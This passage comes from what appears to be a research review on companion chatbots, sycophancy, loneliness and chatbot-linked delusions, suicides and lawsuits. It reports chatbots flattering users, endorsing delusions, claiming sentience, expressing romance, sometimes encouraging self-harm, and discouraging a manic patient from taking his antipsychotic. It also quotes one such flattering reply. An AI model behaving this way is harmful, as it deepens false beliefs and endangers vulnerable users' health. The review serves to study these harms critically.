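*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) has better data on timing. Folk and Dunn surveyed about 2,000 adults from four countries four times over a year (Association for Psychological Science, *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*). As mentioned earlier, their survey linked isolation and chatbot use in both directions, but the link from chatbot use to later isolation relied on a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss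 of connection. This fits Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that feelings about relationships change more readily than the relationships themselves.

### Companions that relieve loneliness

Some experiments have found that companion chatbots make people less lonely. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) had people spend 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to another person online, using YouTube or doing nothing. Loneliness fell by about a quarter of a standard deviation after either kind of conversation. It did not change significantly among those who used YouTube, and it rose among those who did nothing. In a separate experiment, daily conversations with a companion chatbot reduced loneliness throughout a week.

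The comparison with human company is weaker than it sounds, because the other person was a stranger recruited online for the same experiment, and only 54 people remained in the chatbot group and 46 in the human one after the researchers excluded those who had misunderstood the questions. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a longer study with a different result. Texting a randomly chosen peer every day relieved loneliness more than texting a chatbot, although the peers had met briefly beforehand.

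A chatbot could comfort someone for an evening and still leave them lonelier after a year. In Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), Yutong Zhang, the Character.AI survey's lead author, compares AI companionship to a "social snack", which eases the need for company without meeting it.

De Freitas and colleagues found that AI companions relieve loneliness largely by making people feel heard. That feeling is very close to the sense of being understood that drew Ibrahim and colleagues' participants to the sycophantic chatbot, so the benefit and the risk may have the same source. A chatbot might be able to make people feel heard while disagreeing with them. The three-week trial couldn't test this because its neutral chatbot lacked the validating language as well as the bias.

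### Users with nobody to displace

A common reply to the worry that AI companions displace human relationships is that some users have few relationships to displace. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) suggests that companions may especially help people who face barriers to ordinary social life, such as a disability. But *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) cites research suggesting that heavy, dependent use can worsen loneliness, especially for people who already lack support.

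The Character.AI survey gives this reply some support. Across all types of use, more intensive users had higher well-being, and the link was stronger among people with small social networks (0.36 points per standard deviation of use) than among those with large ones (0.14). These published coefficients contradict Stanford HAI's report that intense use went with poor well-being among people with small networks. The positive link may partly reflect enthusiasm, since the intensity scale includes pride in using chatbots. Using chatbots mainly for companionship was linked to lower well-being, and this link did not differ significantly by network size, so there was no sign that companionship made up for a lack of friends.

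In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, too, the effects of flattery were not concentrated among people with weak social ties. Flattery may therefore be no more likely to weaken isolated people's ties to others than anyone else's.

Flattery can still harm a user who has nobody for the chatbot to displace. If nobody corrects the user, $c$ is already zero and the chatbot can't do harm by lowering it, but the flattery keeps its full effect. Without friends, the unattached user in the earlier example would end the month with 1 point of unwarranted conviction instead of 0.5. Such users may benefit most from a chatbot's company and also be most at risk from its flattery, unless the chatbot will disagree with them.

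## Delusions and suicides linked to chatbots

The most serious harms that people blame on chatbot flattery are delusions and suicides. A delusion is a false belief that a person keeps however strong the evidence against it. It is one symptom of psychosis, a loss of contact with reality that can also involve hallucinations and disordered thinking. The press often calls delusions linked to chatbots "AI psychosis", but this isn't a diagnosis. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* that accounts of such cases mention delusions far more often than hallucinations. Researchers use the term "delusional spiral" for a long exchange in which user and chatbot reinforce and elaborate a false belief.

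It would be unethical to run an experiment that tries to make people delusional, so the evidence comes from chat histories, case reports, lawsuits and simulations. These are fairly good evidence of what people and chatbots wrote to each other, but much weaker evidence of whether the chatbot caused the illness or whether attachment made it worse.

### The feedback loop

Dohnány and colleagues argue that a spiral needs contributions from both sides. Suppose a woman suspects that her colleagues left her out of lunch on purpose. The loop could run like this:

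1. She tells the chatbot, and it agrees that the exclusion sounds deliberate. Training on human approval has made such agreement likely.
2. The reply is fluent and confident, so she counts it as an independent opinion, although it mostly repeats her own.
3. She writes her next message with more conviction. The chatbot bases each reply on the whole conversation, so its answers fit her suspicion more and more closely.
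4. She feels understood and begins to see the chatbot as a friend, which makes her less inclined to doubt it.
5. She spends more time with it and less with people who might suggest an innocent explanation.

The chatbot's agreement and her conviction could reinforce each other even if she never saw the chatbot as a friend. An emotional bond would speed this up by making her less wary and bringing her back more often.

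Dohnány and colleagues simulated the lunch example 300 times, with GPT-4o-mini playing both the user and the chatbot for ten turns. More paranoia in the chatbot's message predicted more in the user's next one (coefficient 0.37), and the user's paranoia predicted the chatbot's slightly more strongly (0.45). The simulation shows that the loop can occur in text, but the researchers had instructed some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia, and a language model playing a user may be more easily led than a person.

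The user's bond with the chatbot is the part of the loop with the least evidence. Two of the researchers have seen similar dynamics in British patients with emerging psychosis or mania, and press reports often describe an emotional relationship with the chatbot. But Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that there is little direct evidence that anthropomorphism makes people's beliefs easier to shift. They cite a population quiz by Colombatto and colleagues, in which perceived intelligence predicted who took the advice and perceived consciousness did not.

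They call the result a technological *folie à deux*, after a rare condition in which two people share a delusion. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects that in the classic condition, a psychotic person passes a delusion to someone close who isn't psychotic, whereas a chatbot has no psychosis. This is a fair criticism of the name, but the loop requires only that the chatbot's replies follow the user's beliefs and in turn influence those beliefs.

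### Nineteen chat histories

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed record of such conversations. The researchers collected 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Many of the histories came through a support group called the Human Line Project. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o. They excluded histories that showed no sign of delusions, so the sample can't show how often chatbot use leads to delusions.

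The researchers read samples of the conversations and drew up 28 codes, such as "the assistant implies or claims it is sentient". Google's Gemini 3 Flash then scored every message from 0 to 10 on each relevant code, and a score above a threshold counted as a match. To check the results, the researchers coded 560 items themselves. Gemini agreed with the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time, but people confirmed only 183 of the 299 matches it flagged.

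The table shows the average share of messages that matched some of the codes, and how many matches people confirmed in the check.

| Message | Average share | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot praises, encourages or reassures | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot claims or implies sentience | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
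| Chatbot expresses romantic interest | 9.1% | 11 of 12 |
| User expresses a delusion | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |
| User expresses romantic interest | 5.8% | 9 of 12 |

The figures for sentience and the chatbot's romantic language are therefore more reliable than the one for grand significance, which is probably much too high. Moore and colleagues also report that more than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, or more than 80% according to another passage in their paper. They count summaries of what the user said as sycophantic, along with encouragement such as "You're on the right track", which may be deserved. The study also had no comparison group, so it is unclear whether these users received more flattery than others do.

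According to the coding, all 19 users expressed romantic interest at least once, and 15 did so in at least five messages. The second figure is safer given the false matches. All 19 also treated the chatbot as sentient, a belief the researchers count as delusional. A user who believes that a conscious chatbot loves her therefore counts as both attached and deluded, so attachment and delusion will appear together in the data even if neither causes the other.

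Romance and other delusions did not always occur together. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. But the user was about 0.4 times as likely as usual to express a delusion. Moore and colleagues noticed that some users had romances with the chatbot, while others treated it as a partner in fantastical scientific discoveries. From their reading, they judged that belief in a sentient companion often came before other delusions, but they did not test this order statistically.

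They did test which messages preceded longer conversations. After a romantic message from either side, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long as after other messages. After the chatbot claimed or implied sentience, the rest was more than 50% longer. The comparison adjusts for how far through the conversation each message came, but halfway through, a conversation of 1,000 messages still has ten times as many left as one of 100. The result therefore shows little more than that romantic messages tend to occur in long conversations. Romance may keep people talking, but it may also take a long conversation to develop, or the chatbot may drift from its usual character as the conversation goes on.

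Users expressed suicidal thoughts or thoughts of self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%. The second figure may be too high, because people checked 10 messages coded this way and confirmed only 3. One of the 19 users, who had declared love for the chatbot and believed that AI was sentient, died by suicide.

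*DelusionEval* (2026) turned the transcripts of 18 users into 677 test conversations and found that current chatbots still show behaviours typical of delusional spirals.

### Whether the chatbot leads or echoes

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots influence users' delusions or merely repeat ones that would have developed anyway. It used almost the same messages from 19 users, and a statistical model in which each delusional message raises the odds of further ones, an effect that fades over time. The model fitted the data much better when it allowed the chatbot's messages to influence the user's.

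The user's delusional messages affected the chatbot strongly but briefly, whereas the chatbot's affected the user less strongly but for longer. The largest accumulated effect was from the chatbot's earlier delusional messages on its own later ones. On average, they roughly tripled the odds that its next message would be delusional. They also raised by about half the odds that the user's next message would be delusional.

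Once a chatbot has said something delusional, it may continue in order to stay consistent with its earlier messages, even if the user is no longer asking for agreement. Users' attachment could prolong this. Some users studied by Moore and colleagues feared losing "their" chatbot and wrote ritual messages to carry its personality into new conversations. These messages could also carry over the delusion.

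The analysis shows that one kind of message tends to follow another, but not that one causes the other. If a user's mania worsens over an evening, both sides' messages may become stranger, and the chatbot's messages will then predict the user's without influencing them. The coding could also exaggerate the link, because the language model that labelled each message was also given the three before it. A delusional reply from the chatbot might lead the model to label an ambiguous answer from the user as delusional.

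### How a rational user can spiral

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) show in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* that a delusional spiral doesn't require illness or careless thinking. They simulate a user who updates her beliefs perfectly by Bayes' rule. Batista and Griffiths' model of selected evidence works similarly, but Chandra and colleagues follow the user for 100 rounds of conversation.

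Suppose she thinks it equally likely that vaccines are safe, which is true, or dangerous. In each round she voices one of these views, choosing it as often as she believes it. The chatbot has two facts to hand and reports one. In the simulation, a fact points to danger with probability 3/5 if vaccines are dangerous and 2/5 if they are safe. She assumes that the chatbot chose the fact impartially, so a fact that points to danger changes her odds like this:

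$$\frac{P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{fact})}{P(\text{safe} \mid \text{fact})} = \frac{P(\text{dangerous})}{P(\text{safe})} \times \frac{3/5}{2/5}$$

One fact pointing to danger raises her odds from 1 to 1.5, a probability of 60%. A second raises them to 2.25, or 69%. Once facts pointing to danger outnumber those pointing to safety by 12, she is over 99% sure, the level that Chandra and colleagues call catastrophic.

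With an impartial chatbot, a simulated user almost never spirals into a false belief in danger, because most facts indicate safety. A sycophantic chatbot supports whatever she has just said, inventing a fact if necessary. Once she leans towards danger, she voices that view more often and so hears more support for it. If the chatbot flatters in every round, half of simulated users reach 99% confidence in the false belief. Even if it flatters in only a tenth of rounds, spirals are significantly more common than with the impartial chatbot.

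A chatbot that never lies can still cause spirals. Although vaccines are safe, there is a 64% chance that at least one of its two facts points to danger:

$$1 - (3/5)^2 = 0.64$$

When she voices the false view, a chatbot that always flatters her therefore supports it 64% of the time, compared with 40% for an impartial chatbot. Spirals are rarer than with a chatbot that can lie, partly because the flattering chatbot supports the true view 84% of the time when she voices it.

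Users who know that the chatbot may be flattering them also spiral less often, but some still do. Chandra and colleagues give the example of Eugene Torres, an accountant who started using a chatbot for office tasks and came to believe he was trapped in a false universe. At one point he suspected that it was flattering him, but he kept using it.

The simulated user has no feelings about the chatbot, so a spiral doesn't require attachment, but judging from the model, attachment could speed one up. An attached user might get through 100 rounds in a weekend instead of a year, hear more flattery in each round, or see less of her friends. Suppose the chatbot gives her three more facts a day for the false view than against it. Alone, she would be more than 99% sure of it in four days. If friends gave her two equally convincing facts a day against it, she would take 12 days.

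As in Batista and Griffiths' model, a bond would make each reply more persuasive only if the user would otherwise have suspected flattery.

Chandra and colleagues' model explains how someone could become confident of something false, but not why the belief then resists all evidence, as a delusion does by definition. An ideal Bayesian would give up the belief given enough good evidence.

### Two patients

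Case reports provide the medical history that chat logs lack. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, Shah and Morrin (2026) describe a man in his 30s with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department. About a week earlier, he had taken large amounts of psilocybin along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He then slept for about five hours in six nights and talked intensively to ChatGPT. He believed his brain had been rewired and perfected.

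In the transcript, ChatGPT gave some sensible advice, such as to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan, but mostly it encouraged him. "Your brain isn't fried. It's finally unboxed," it wrote. It also discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic the hospital had prescribed. He refused the drug and said a chatbot's advice had influenced him. Doctors then detained him under the Mental Health Act.

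Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause of the episode. Lack of sleep can also bring on mania. The man recovered over several weeks in which he slept, stayed off drugs, took olanzapine for part of the time and had no access to ChatGPT, so it is impossible to say how much being away from ChatGPT helped. The evidence that the chatbot interfered with his treatment is stronger than the evidence that it made him ill, although people with mania often refuse medication anyway.

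He later wrote that he had used AI for years and already trusted it as a source when, during the long conversation, he "started to feel attached" and ignored his family, friends and doctors. The attachment may have been a symptom, since he was also overfamiliar with strangers that week. It could still have made matters worse by turning him away from people who could see that he was ill.

Joseph Pierre and colleagues published an earlier case, summarised by Olisaeloka and colleagues, of a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. The chatbot assured her that she wasn't crazy. She had been sleeping badly and taking prescription stimulants for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) add in *Characterizing the spiral* that she relapsed when she went back to the chatbot.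 She had also stopped taking antipsychotics, so it is unclear which change caused the relapse. Her attachment to her brother, rather than to the chatbot, seems to have drawn her to it.

### Reports from users and families

Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed a larger set of cases in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*. They used 185 reports that the Human Line Project had collected through a form on its website and that contained enough detail. Affected users had written 95 of them, and relatives, friends or others had written the remaining 90. Clinicians judged that delusions were clearly present in 102 cases. In 50 of these, according to the report, the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs.

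Companionship was the most common reason for using the chatbot, but it was mentioned in 20.0% of reports, only one report more than creativity or leisure (19.5%), so this is weak evidence that attachment plays a large part. Among reports with delusions, the most common theme was belief that the AI was conscious (46.1%). The form for relatives and friends included direct questions about this belief and about isolation, so both may look more prominent than they would have in spontaneous accounts.

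Other possible causes were common. Earlier mental illness was mentioned in a third of the reports and in more than half of those written by the users themselves. Lack of sleep was mentioned in 15.7%. Four reports, all written by someone other than the user, described a death by suicide. Nobody verified the accounts, and Morrin and colleagues present them as an early safety signal that can't establish how common such harms are or what causes them.

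### The Garcia and Raine lawsuits

The deaths of two American teenagers drew the most public attention. Sewell Setzer III, 14, had used Character.AI, and Adam Raine, 16, had used ChatGPT.

Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google in a federal court in Florida in October 2024. She alleged that her son had formed an intense romantic bond with a chatbot playing a fictional character and had withdrawn from ordinary life. She also alleged that Character.AI had designed its chatbots to seem like real people. In May 2025 the judge let most of her claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In such a ruling, a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a case. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so there was no trial on whether the chatbot had contributed to the death.

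Raine's parents sued OpenAI in a California court in August 2025. They allege that their son first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to confide in it more than in anyone else, and that it validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from turning to his family. OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025, saying that ChatGPT had repeatedly urged him to seek help and that he had broken the company's terms of use. That month, according to Moore and colleagues, two legal organisations filed seven more lawsuits against OpenAI, with allegations that included dependency, delusions and suicide.

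The two cases relate to different parts of the argument about amplification. Garcia's allegations are mainly about attachment, which could do harm without any flattery. The Raines' allegations combine attachment, validation and the loss of other people's influence, much like the loop Dohnány and colleagues describe. A court could accept all of them without deciding whether the same replies would have done less harm to a boy who wasn't attached to the chatbot. Suicide also usually has several causes, and plaintiffs present the one for which they seek damages.

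### OpenAI's weekly estimates

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was around 560,000 people. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of users, or about 1.2 million, show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and that the same percentage have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

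These counts show that many people in crisis talk to ChatGPT, but not that ChatGPT caused their crises. The World Health Organization estimates that roughly one person in 300 has schizophrenia. If people with schizophrenia used ChatGPT as much as everyone else, about 2.7 million of its 800 million users would have the condition, even if the chatbot had never harmed anyone. Many of them would show no signs of it in a given week, so OpenAI's figure isn't surprisingly high.

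The estimates are also sensitive to small errors because the signs are so rare. Suppose 0.02% of users really show signs of psychosis or mania, and OpenAI's detection system wrongly flags another 0.05%. The total would be 0.07%, but five out of seven flagged users would be false alarms. The published totals also don't include the number of people who appear in more than one group, so they can't be used to check whether attached users are more likely to show signs of psychosis.

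A comparison over time would be better evidence than a single week's total. OpenAI could check whether signs of psychosis became more common among existing users during the few days its flattering GPT-4o update was live in April 2025, and less common after it withdrew the update. Even a clear rise could be partly due to the chatbot drawing out beliefs users already had.

### Whether the illness came first

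Many psychiatrists suspect that chatbots mostly shape an illness that has already begun. People with psychosis have long built new technology into their delusions, without anyone concluding that the technology caused their illness. In 1919 the psychoanalyst Viktor Tausk described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" controlled them, and later patients attributed similar powers to radio, television and satellites.

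In *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Tong, Gong and Yao (2026) list several ways AI may be involved in reported cases. AI may supply the theme of an existing psychotic illness or of a mood disorder with psychotic symptoms. Stress connected with AI may bring on psychosis in a vulnerable person. Or a flattering chatbot may strengthen an odd belief in someone who never becomes psychotic. They say that existing reports aren't enough to tell these possibilities apart reliably.

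Early illness could also explain the heavy use. A person entering mania sleeps little, talks a great deal and has many grand ideas, and a chatbot is available at night when other people are asleep. The long conversations and the feeling of a special bond would then be early symptoms. The lack of a psychiatric history in many cases is weak evidence against this view, because everyone who develops a psychotic illness has a first episode.

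The comparison with radio is less convincing because a chatbot can respond to a user's suspicions and develop them. Augustin and colleagues describe a press report of a man who asked ChatGPT to search a restaurant receipt for hidden messages. The response included supposed references to his mother, his former girlfriend and intelligence agencies. He may well have been ill already, but the receipt itself could not have supplied those details.

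The timing of the reported harms offers some support for a larger role. Most of the 86 reports to the Human Line Project that gave a date placed the start of the harm between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI released its flattering update and began letting ChatGPT draw on past conversations. But ChatGPT's audience was also growing, and the project's reporting form opened in August, when events from that spring and summer were fresh in people's minds.

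The two views may be right about different people. If chatbots were causing many new illnesses, first episodes of psychosis should become more common as chatbot use spreads, and national health records could show this. If chatbots only supply the content of delusions, the number of episodes should stay about the same, but more of them should involve AI. In that case much of the attachment in these reports would be a symptom too, and preventing it would not prevent the illness. The content could still matter a great deal to the patient. Someone who believes a radio is controlling him may ask a doctor for help, but ChatGPT told the man in Shah and Morrin's report that his doctors had failed to understand him.

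## Which users are more susceptible

Calling a user "vulnerable" to flattery can mean that they become attached to a chatbot more readily, that the same flattering answer changes their mind more, or that the same change of mind does them more harm.

The man who called his sister selfish could be vulnerable in any of these ways. If he fears rejection, he may quickly come to depend on a chatbot that never rejects him. If he is easily reassured, one flattering reply may convince him that he was right. If his sister is his only close relative, refusing to apologise could hurt him far more than it would hurt a man with a large family.

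A personal trait moderates the effect of flattery only if flattery changes people's minds more or less depending on that trait. This can be tested by replacing attachment with the trait in the regression. Most research on vulnerable groups instead measures who becomes attached or dependent, and much of it doesn't involve flattery.

### People who fear abandonment

Attachment anxiety is a lasting tendency to fear that other people will leave and to need a lot of reassurance that they won't. People who have it may also form a bond with a chatbot. Heng and Zhang (2025), in *Attachment Anxiety and Problematic Use of Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 504 Chinese users of conversational AI, with an average age of 22.5. They asked about attachment anxiety, emotional attachment to the AI, the tendency to see it as human-like ("I think AI is alive") and problematic use, such as failed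 attempts to cut down.

People with more attachment anxiety reported a stronger bond with the AI (a correlation of 0.50) and more problematic use (0.48). Both links were stronger among people who tended to anthropomorphise. According to the published coefficients, each extra point of attachment anxiety went with 0.42 points more problematic use among people one standard deviation above average in anthropomorphism, but only 0.10 among those one standard deviation below.

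This is some of the most direct evidence that anthropomorphism and attachment anxiety go together with problematic use, but it has several weaknesses. The bond and problematic use correlated so closely (0.80) that the two questionnaires may partly measure the same thing. The reporting is also careless. The abstract gives the sample as 54 people, and the paper says 38.7% of the link passes through the bond, whereas its coefficients imply about two thirds. Because everyone answered only once, the survey can't show what came first. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* points out that attachment insecurity may precede the use of AI, emerge alongside it or reflect an unmeasured background condition.

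Heng and Zhang did not measure flattery. People who need reassurance might well be easier to flatter, or they might return to the chatbot often without believing it more than other users do. Someone who keeps asking whether a partner still loves them, for example, is evidently not convinced by the answer for long.

### Lonely and isolated people

Liu, Shih and colleagues (2026), in *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, surveyed 666 adults recruited through Chinese online communities for AI companions. They asked how well the AI met people's psychological needs, such as feeling accepted, and how emotionally dependent on it they were. The two were more strongly associated among lonely people, with a standardised slope of 0.41 for those high in loneliness and 0.23 for those low in it. Attachment anxiety strengthened the association by almost the same amount.

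The result for loneliness depended heavily on 83 people who used less common platforms. Among the 583 users of five named companion apps, the interaction was smaller (0.057 instead of 0.086) and no longer significant. A candid chatbot that listens well could also make someone feel accepted, so the study doesn't show that lonely people are more responsive to flattery.

The users most strongly bonded to AI are not necessarily the loneliest. *Self-Expansion Through AI* sorted 467 British and American users who chatted with AI for social purposes into five groups. The most bonded group, 6.5% of the sample, was the least lonely, averaging 2.63 on a seven-point loneliness scale. The group that treated the AI most like a tool averaged 4.05. The bond may have relieved loneliness, or sociable people may bond with chatbots as readily as with other people. The most bonded group had only about 30 people,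 so the estimate is rough, but it suggests that a loneliness questionnaire would be a poor way to find strongly attached users.

The most bonded group was also unsure whether the AI could feel anything, rating its capacity for feelings 3.94 out of 7 on average, just below the midpoint. So many of the most attached users may already half believe a warning that chatbots have no feelings.

The three-week trial in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* is the best test of whether isolated people are more responsive to flattery. Flattery did not have larger effects on people with weak social ties. In other planned tests, the researchers found no larger effects among agreeable people, people with closer confidants or people who already trusted AI.

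### Similar use, different outcomes

Averages can hide opposite responses among users, so some researchers sort companion chatbot users into types. In *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025) surveyed 404 people who had used a companion chatbot at least weekly for a month or more. They then used cluster analysis to group people with similar answers and settled on seven types. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), an extended version of the study, reports the size of each group.

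About 23% were "well-adjusted moderate users", who used the chatbot an average amount and were not very lonely. Another 14%, the "lonely moderate users", also used it an average amount but were very lonely. The "fulfilled dependent users" (18%) had longer sessions than almost every other group but were less lonely than average.

Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes conclude that companion chatbots can help some people and harm others. Their user types alone can't establish this, because the researchers used loneliness to help define the groups, so the groups were bound to differ in loneliness. The lonely moderate users may also have been just as lonely before they tried a chatbot. A regression better supports the more modest claim that you can tell little about a person's situation from how much they use a chatbot. Use did not directly predict loneliness, but neuroticism, social network size and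 problematic use did.

The fulfilled dependent users seem to be doing well, so a well-being survey would not identify them as vulnerable, even though they spend a lot of time with a chatbot that may be agreeing with them. Nobody has tested whether flattery changes their minds more than other people's.

### Adolescents

Adolescents seem likely to form bonds with chatbots because they are sensitive to what their peers think of them and have less experience of relationships. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) tested which style of chatbot appeals to adolescents by showing 284 American children aged 11 to 15, and their parents, two conversations in which a student complains that classmates ignored their ideas for a group project.

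Both chatbots encouraged the student to talk to the group. The "relational" one said that it cared, that it was proud of the student and that "I've got your back no matter what happens". The "transparent" one was kind but said that AI doesn't have feelings. Among the children who expressed a preference or liked both equally, 66.8% preferred the relational chatbot and 13.8% the transparent one. Fewer parents (53.4%) preferred the relational one for their child. The children also found the relational chatbot more human-like and emotionally closer, and trusted it somewhat more (3.95 compared with 3.64 out of 5).

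Children who preferred the relational chatbot had worse family relationships and more stress and anxiety than those who preferred the transparent one. But they scored close to average, with 51.3 for anxiety and 46.6 for family relationships on scales with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. Kim and colleagues therefore overstate the difference when they describe these children as socially and emotionally vulnerable. The gap in anxiety arose mainly because the roughly 35 children who preferred the transparent chatbot were unusually calm, averaging 44.9.

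The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that a warm, committed style appeals to most young adolescents, and weaker evidence that it appeals especially to troubled ones. The children only read the conversations, so the experiment can't show whether they would have become attached. It also can't show whether flattery changes adolescents' minds more than adults', because both chatbots gave the same advice and the analysis left out the parents' ratings of the chatbots. No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned adolescents to flattering and candid answers about their own behaviour. The deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine show how serious the outcome can be when a teenager in crisis confides in a chatbot, but they don't show whether teenagers are more susceptible to flattery than adults.

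### Older people and people with cognitive impairment

The evidence on older people is more encouraging. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou. The 168 who used AI for companionship were less lonely than non-users, and the difference was larger among people with few friends and relatives to rely on (1.61 points at the lower quartile of social connectedness, compared with 0.67 at the upper).

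But among the companionship users, each extra point of emotional dependence went with 0.75 points more loneliness, even after adjusting for how often people used the AI. So an isolated widow who is distressed when a chatbot is unavailable may be in a very different situation from one who enjoys talking to it. This was another one-time survey, so the chatbot may have relieved loneliness, or the loneliest people may have been less likely to try one. It had no younger comparison group and did not measure flattery, so it can't show whether age makes people more susceptible.

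The study did not examine people with dementia either, and there seems to be no experiment on how flattery affects them. Memory loss could make flattery more harmful. If a daughter corrects something the chatbot told her mother, the mother may forget the correction and hear the same flattering answer again the next day. But she might also forget the flattery, so it is unclear whether memory loss increases or reduces the harm.

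### People prone to psychosis or mania

For people prone to psychosis or mania, some of the three kinds of vulnerability are much better supported than others. The best supported is that a false belief does them more damage. A student wrongly told that an essay is brilliant may get a disappointing mark, whereas the manic patient described by Shah and Morrin refused an antipsychotic after ChatGPT discouraged him from taking it.

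Whether flattery also changes their minds more is mostly a matter of inference. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on AI psychosis. Six were conceptual, and the seventh tested chatbots on simulated users with increasingly delusional thoughts. The chatbots were especially likely to reinforce delusions that the user expressed indirectly. This suggests that people in the early stages of an illness may receive more unwarranted agreement, because the signs are harder to recognise. However, a simulated user can't show how a real patient would respond to that agreement.

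It is also uncertain whether such people become attached more easily. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) proposes that dependence on a chatbot can resemble a behavioural addiction and interact with an existing vulnerability to psychosis, but it is a viewpoint based on early clinical observations and does not test the idea. Olisaeloka and colleagues consider it equally plausible that psychiatric vulnerability leads to intensive use, which then makes the illness worse.

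These concerns don't apply equally to everyone with a mental health problem. The review *Conversational AI and Personal Growth* found that people with mild to moderate problems tended to benefit most from conversational AI, while severe problems left people less able to engage productively.

### What general samples can detect

In experiments on the general public, such as those by Cheng and colleagues, adjusting for personal traits hardly changed the average effect of flattery. This is the main evidence against the idea that one group of users is especially susceptible.

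Flattery can affect some people more than others even when the average effect is stable. Suppose it moves half the participants by 1.5 points and the other half by 0.5. The average effect is 1 point, and it will still be about 1 point after researchers adjust for whatever distinguishes the two halves, because random assignment has already spread both kinds of people evenly between the flattering and candid chatbots. To find the difference, researchers have to compare the effects in the two halves directly. Cheng and colleagues also made such comparisons and found few differences.

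Rare conditions are a bigger problem. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, an experiment with 800 people would include, on average, fewer than one such person. About three would have schizophrenia if it were as common among participants as in the general population, but acutely ill people are unlikely to sign up. Flattery could affect people with these conditions ten times as much as everyone else without noticeably changing the results.

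This objection doesn't apply to loneliness or weak social ties, because any general sample includes many people with few friends. For these traits, the difficulty is that flattery has small effects, so differences between groups are hard to detect. If the three-week trial's four groups were equal in size, about 680 people in total used the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot. Suppose flattery had an effect of 0.3 standard deviations on the half with weaker ties and 0.1 on the other half. The trial would have detected this difference only about a quarter of the time. Its null result therefore makes a very large difference unlikely but doesn't rule out a moderate one.

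The table shows how far researchers have tested each kind of vulnerability.

| Group | Becomes attached more readily | Flattery changes their minds more | The same false belief does more damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with attachment anxiety | Linked in surveys | No test | No test |
| Lonely or isolated people | Mixed results in surveys | A trial found no larger effects among people with weak ties | Inferred, as fewer people can correct them |
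| Adolescents | Inferred from a preference for relational chatbots | No test | Inferred from individual cases |
| Older people | No comparison with younger people | No test | No test |
| People with dementia | No test | No test | Inferred from memory loss |
| People prone to psychosis or mania | Inferred from individual cases | Inferred from theory and simulations | Supported by case reports |

Researchers could fill some of these gaps by recruiting people for the trait being studied rather than relying on a general sample. For example, they could recruit equal numbers of people with high and low attachment anxiety and give half of each group flattering answers. Encouraging delusions in people with a history of psychosis would be unethical, but a harmless task such as Batista and Griffiths' number game could show whether one-sided evidence makes them overconfident more easily than it does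 other people.

### Attachment as a cause or a sign of need

If most people who become attached were already struggling, attachment may be a sign of need that does little harm itself. The surveys can't settle this, because loneliness and chatbot use may each lead to the other.

In Kirk and colleagues' trial, relationship-seeking chatbots made randomly assigned users slightly more attached, so prior need doesn't fully explain attachment. The trial detected no effect on their emotional health, so a mild bond probably does most users little harm in the short term. A mild bond may become intense only in people with a prior need, but no trial has followed people long enough to find out.

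Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University are studying how people form emotional bonds with chatbots. According to *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026), stronger attachment could make people more susceptible to a chatbot's harmful suggestions. The team is examining court documents from cases of alleged harm and plans to simulate conversations between users and chatbots. Court documents can show whether attachment came before the harm, which a single survey can't. But they leave out attached users who came to no harm. Without those users for comparison, the documents can't show that attachment caused the harm, even if it consistently came first.

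## Warnings, design changes and legal rules

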